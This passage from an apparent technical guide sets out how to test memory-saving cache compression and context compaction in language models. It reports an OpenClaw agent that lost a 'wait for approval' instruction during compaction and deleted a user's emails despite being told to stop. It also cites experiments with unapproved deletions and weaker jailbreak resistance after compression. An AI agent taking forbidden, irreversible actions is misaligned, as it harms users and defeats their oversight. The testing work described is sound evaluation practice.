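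The leaks were worst at intermediate cache budgets. With very little cache left, the model no longer had the text it would have leaked. Testing only the full and smallest caches could therefore miss the problem, so the test has to include the budget the product will use.

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs. One protects chosen words from eviction, and the other makes the method keep the same share of each instruction. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping equal shares scored 0.22 for StreamingLLM on Llama 3, but only 0.006 for H2O, which is within the reported uncertainty of 0.013. The repairs are worth trying, but the repaired method still needs testing.

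Memory-saving methods can also worsen a model's safety behaviour. Liu and colleagues included JailBreakV, a set of prompts designed to get harmful content out of a model, in KVFundaBench. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores, including 89.0 with a full cache.

| Method | 40% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChunkKV | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| PyramidKV | 88.8 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| SnapKV | 88.8 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
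| H2O | 85.6 | 71.8 | 65.4 |
| StreamingLLM | 87.3 | 65.0 | 53.1 |

The choice of method matters much more here than the budget. But the paper calls the score the "attack success rate" while treating a lower score as worse. If that name were right, compression would have made the model safer. The paper's discussion of the result makes it more plausible that a lower score is worse, but because of the contradiction, an evaluator should check the numbers against a sample of the model's responses to see whether the compressed model refused the request, complied, or lost track of what it was asked.

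A method fails this requirement if the compressed model's rate of breaking an instruction exceeds the full-cache model's by more than a preset limit. For an instruction such as "never send a payment without approval", that limit should be very low. The test should use each important instruction many times, since 300 clean trials spread over 30 instructions are only 10 trials of each.

### Check what a summary leaves out

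Compaction can drop an instruction completely, and in at least one public case a user blamed it for real damage. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent kept going when she told it to stop. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

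The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. The explanation is Yue's own, but a later experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b the same kind of task and told it not to act without permission. Before compaction, it made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction at 100K tokens, it made unapproved deletions in 30 sessions, or in 13 when the user repeated the instruction in the next message.

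The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the instruction. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with 5 follow-up messages, so there may be only 20 separate summaries, and the rates are less certain than they look. Still, an increase from 0 to 30 sessions with deleted emails is large.

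Summaries lose other instructions too. Wang and colleagues placed 15 different instructions in long conversations and agent histories, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. This may overstate the loss in ordinary chats, because each long chat joined about 128 unrelated conversations, and a summary could reasonably drop an instruction from the first. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that were already part of real coding tasks.

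In one set of agent histories, the summaries kept about 90% of instructions from 10K-token inputs, but that share fell as the inputs grew to 100K. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to cover more text.

Task scores can hide the loss of instructions. Salle and colleagues used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, yet scores hardly changed for the models with million-token windows. The agent can recover its code and notes from disk, but the rules exist only in the context. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

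A better design keeps instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the instructions and copy them word for word into the new context, which kept over 90% of them. The evaluator should check both the summary and the agent's behaviour, after the first compaction and again after as many compactions as a long session would have. The system fails if the agent takes an action that an earlier instruction ruled out.

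### Ask some questions after compression

If users upload a document and then ask about it, the evaluator has to compress the cache before adding the question, because Luo and colleagues found that the order of these steps can change which method performs best.

Testers should compress each document once and then ask several questions about different parts of it, because users ask follow-up questions. At least one question should need the whole document. The person writing the questions shouldn't know which tokens the method kept.

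The same applies to agents, which may need an early tool result hours later for a reason nobody foresaw. A method fails if performance on later questions drops by more than the margin, even if it passes on the first question. It can still suit a product in which the full question always arrives with the text.

### Measure memory, speed and answer length on the real server

A method that passes every accuracy test may still not be worth deploying, because some software doesn't free the memory of deleted entries. The evaluator therefore has to measure the chip's actual memory use on the server that will run the product.

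Gao and colleagues measured speed on server software that already uses memory efficiently. The table shows tokens processed per second as a multiple of the speed without compression. Splitting a model over several chips speeds up the uncompressed version too, which leaves less to gain from compression.

| Method | Reading the prompt, 1 chip | Writing, 1 chip | Writing, 2 chips | Writing, 4 chips |
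|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI, 4-bit | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GEAR, 4-bit | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| H2O | 0.58 | 1.34 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

H2O generated text 34% faster on one chip but 31% slower on two. It also processed prompts at little more than half the normal speed, because it needs attention scores that fast attention software doesn't save. These results are from 2025 and the software has changed since, so the exact figures won't hold for a new server. Speed is worth measuring again there because a memory-saving method can make the model slower.

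Compression can also make answers longer. When Gao and colleagues compared answers to 1,000 real chat requests, compression made 21% to 27% of them at least 50% longer, depending on the method, and 7% to 17% at least 50% shorter. Changing the randomness setting also changed the length of many answers, but the shares that became longer and shorter were more similar.

A longer answer can cancel out a speed gain. If a method makes the model write 1.34 times as fast but the answer is 1.5 times as long, the user waits 12% longer for the full answer. Longer answers also run into output limits more often, which lowers accuracy on long lists. The evaluator should therefore let the model finish its answers and record the total time, instead of measuring speed at a fixed length.

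In a test with four chips and ten requests per second, the average time per request was 11.4 seconds without compression, 9.1 with KIVI and 13.4 with GEAR. A method fails if it saves neither memory nor time on the company's own traffic, because it then has no benefit to weigh against the risk.

### Keep a way back to the full cache

Some failures will get past any test, so the system needs a way to go back to the original information. The simplest option is to send some requests to a server that doesn't compress its cache. Gao and colleagues tried this with one chip that kept the full cache and three that compressed it, and sent each request to the chip where a predictor expected it to finish first. The average time to finish a request fell to between 6.3 and 7.4 seconds. Their router chose the fastest chip, but a company could route for accuracy instead and send counting questions to the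 full cache.

Kumar and colleagues built a finer-grained fallback into VerKV. It works as follows:

1. After reading the prompt, the system keeps a sample of tokens on the chip and moves the complete cache to ordinary memory.
2. It also keeps a rough sketch of every key on the chip, which takes up 1.76% of the size of the full cache.
3. At each attention step, it uses the sketch to estimate how much error the missing tokens cause.
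4. If the estimate is above a chosen tolerance, it fetches the tokens that would reduce the error most.

With Qwen3-4B at 32K tokens, VerKV scored 86.7 on RULER at its default tolerance, compared with 88.0 for the full cache. It kept a sixteenth of the cache on the chip and generated text 1.6 times as fast as a system that fetched the whole cache from ordinary memory for every token.

The fallback doesn't reduce the total memory needed, because the complete cache is still stored. It is also much slower than keeping the full cache on the chip. Even when it fetched almost nothing, it took 36.6 milliseconds per token instead of 5.8. VerKV therefore makes much more sense when the full cache doesn't fit on the chip than when it does.

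The method's error guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. With exact attention weights, fewer than 1% of steps exceeded the tolerance, against a target of at most 10%. With the rough sketch, the system missed that target at tolerances of 1%, 5% (the default) and 10%, and met it only at 30%. The guarantee also covers only one sum inside one attention step, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer.

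Compaction needs its own fallback because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps. Saving the old context to a file only helps if the agent knows when to look at the file and can find what it needs. When Salle and colleagues tried this on PaperBench, the two models with large windows scored about the same as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

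An evaluator can test a fallback to the full cache by giving it questions that the memory-saving method is known to get wrong. The fallback fails if it misses too many of them, or if it uses the full cache so often that the method no longer saves memory.

After release, a company can keep checking the method by rerunning a random 1% of requests with the full cache, where its privacy rules allow, and comparing the answers. At 10,000 requests a day, this gives 800 pairs of answers in eight days. If 5% of the pairs disagree, people have to grade only about 40, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. The company should also watch for longer inputs and new kinds of questions, since the original tests may not cover them.

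### The case for testing less

These requirements are hard for a small company to meet, and many products only look things up. A counting test is of little use for a support assistant that only has to find the right paragraph in a manual. Companies also change models often, and few rerun thousands of test questions each time.

The staff time to write good test questions and read the failures costs more than the computing. Luo and colleagues' 185,700 runs cost about $15, or roughly one cent per million tokens. At that price, a test with 3,900 lists of 128K tokens, run with and without compression, would read about a billion tokens and cost about $10. Long inputs and large models cost more per token, but even at a hundred times the price, the computing would cost about $1,000.

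A better option for a company that tests only retrieval is to deploy the method only for retrieval and say so. It can skip the aggregation tests, but it still needs to check standing instructions, answer length and questions that arrive after compression, because these affect lookups too. It also has to decide how the support assistant handles a question like how many products have a two-year warranty. The assistant can refuse or send the question to the full cache. Otherwise it will be doing aggregation, which the company hasn't tested.

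A company that can't afford the memory for a full cache may have to choose between a large model with a compressed cache and a small model with a full one. The large model could be better even if compression lowers its score by 10 points. The evaluator should compare these two options and set the margin relative to the one the company would otherwise use. The report should still give the loss from compression, because users who later get more memory will want to know how much they could gain by using the full cache.

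Several of the tests have public code, including Wang and colleagues' set of standing instructions and Gao and colleagues' collection of failed questions. Developers don't have to run these tests, and those who do can report an average without results for each task. A customer who needs these results should ask for them before buying.

### A checklist

| Requirement | What to provide | Result that fails |
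|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model, settings, bytes, lengths, scaling classes, when questions arrive | The product goes beyond the tested conditions |
| Baseline | Full-cache score for each class and length, run twice | The baseline is near guessing |
| Length | Results at the shortest and longest lengths served | A loss above the margin at either |
| Margin | Largest acceptable loss and sample size, fixed before the test | The upper limit of the loss exceeds the margin in any class |
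| Regressions | Counts by question type, with examples | Regressions cluster in a task users need |
| Instructions | Repeated trials of each important instruction, at the deployed budget | More violations than the agreed limit |
| Later questions | Several questions per compressed document | Follow-up questions lose more than the margin |
| Serving | Memory on the chip, total time and answer length on real traffic | No saving after all costs |
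| Fallback | Test on known failures, and a plan for monitoring | Too many failures missed, or too little memory saved |

### A filled-in example

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers questions about supplier invoices. Users upload up to 64K tokens of invoices and then ask questions. The company's open model needs 8.6 GB of cache at that length, which 4-bit quantization would reduce to 2.4 GB. The results below are invented, and each question has its own set of invoices.

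| Requirement | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4-bit cache, 8K to 64K tokens, finding facts and counting, question after upload | Complete |
| Baseline at 64K | 97% on facts, 78% on counts | Usable |
| Margin | 2 points for each task | Fixed in advance |
| Facts | 1,000 questions, 12 regressions, 8 gains: loss 0.4 points, upper limit 1.1 | Pass |
| Counts | 4,000 questions, 440 regressions, 320 gains: loss 3.0 points, upper limit 4.1 | Fail |
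| Shortest length, 8K | Upper limit of the loss 0.9 points on facts, 1.8 on counts | Pass |
| Instruction: never approve a payment without asking | No violations in 300 trials: rate below about 1%, the agreed limit | Pass |
| Later questions | Fifth question about each document: upper limit of the loss 1.3 points on facts | Pass |
| Serving | 2.4 GB on the chip, answers 6% longer, total time 18% shorter | Pass |
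| Fallback | Router sends 485 of 500 counting questions to the full cache | Pass |

The company can deploy the 4-bit cache for finding facts and use the full cache for counting. The router mistakenly sends 3% of counting questions to the 4-bit cache, which lowers their scores by about 3 points. If those questions are typical, the average loss on counting is about 0.1 points. If a tenth of all requests are counting questions, the average cache is about 3.0 GB per request at 64K tokens, which keeps most of the memory saving.
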